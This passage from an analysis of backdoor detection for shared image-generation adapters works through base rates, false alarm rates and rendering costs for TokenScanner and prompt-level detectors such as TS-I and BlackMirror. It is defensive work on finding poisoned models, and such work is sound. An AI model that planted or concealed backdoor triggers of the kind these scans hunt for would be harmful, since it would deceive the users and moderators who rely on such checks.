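| 90th percentile (default) | 9.7 | 1,094 | 0.9% |
| 95th percentile | 8.4 | 523 | 1.6% |

More than 98% of flags are false alarms even at the strictest threshold. At the default threshold, half of the flags would be correct only if about one adapter in ten had a backdoor.

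A flag from the scan still raises the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 114, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 in 26,000. These figures assume the same mix of attacks as in the test. If all ten backdoors used VillanDiffusion, TokenScanner would catch eight.

If backdoors are this rare, a single scan would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct. Liu and Zhang's test was too small to show a rate that low. Even if TokenScanner had wrongly flagged none of the 840 public adapters, its true false positive rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.36%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

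Prompt-level detectors have the same problem. If 10 of a service's 100,000 daily prompts contain a trigger, TS-I would block about 3,650 harmless prompts a day at its average false positive rate of 3.65%. BlackMirror, which averages 15%, would block about 15,000. A sharing site can hold a flagged file for further checks, but a service has less time to check a flagged prompt because a user is waiting for the picture.

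### Rendering only the top candidates

Liu and Zhang suggest testing whether TokenScanner's top-ranked tokens activate a backdoor. A site could generate images from the top five tokens of each flagged adapter and clear the adapter if nothing suspicious appeared.

One way to do this is to generate four images for each token with the adapter and four without it, using the same starting noise. This would require 40 images per adapter, which would take about five and a half minutes on an RTX 3090. For the 1,104 adapters flagged at the default threshold, the site would need about 44,000 images and 4.2 days on one card. Repeating the test with the activation word in the prompt would double both figures. At the stricter threshold, the basic test would take two days.

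Running the same test on all 10,000 adapters would take 38 days. In this example, the extra 34 days would be spent looking for the 0.3 backdoored adapters that TokenScanner is expected to miss, so testing only the flagged adapters is a much better use of time.

The number of remaining false alarms depends on $r$, the share of wrongly flagged clean adapters that also look suspicious in the rendering test. If rendering reveals the target whenever the top five include a trigger token (99.4% of cases), the second stage keeps about 9.6 of the 9.7 backdoored adapters. The results for different values of $r$ would then be as follows.

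| $r$ | False alarms left | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 8% |
| 1% | 11 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |

Nobody has measured $r$. Liu and Zhang do not report how often the top tokens of a flagged clean adapter would produce something that looks like a backdoor.

That could happen often, because both the scan and the rendering test can mistake an undisclosed activation word for a trigger.

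Testing five candidate tokens also gives each clean adapter five chances to be flagged by mistake. If the errors are independent, keeping $r$, the false alarm rate per clean adapter, at 1% requires a rate of about 0.2% per token. A looser test would give moderators more clean adapters to review, while a stricter one might miss a small change such as a logo on a shirt.

Liu and Zhang already have 92 clean adapters that TokenScanner wrongly flagged. Rendering 40 images for each would take about eight and a half hours on an RTX 3090 and give a first measurement of $r$. But even if none of these adapters looked suspicious, $r$ could plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing that $r$ is below 1% would require about 300 wrongly flagged adapters, none of which looked suspicious, and finding that many would mean scanning about 2,700 clean ones.
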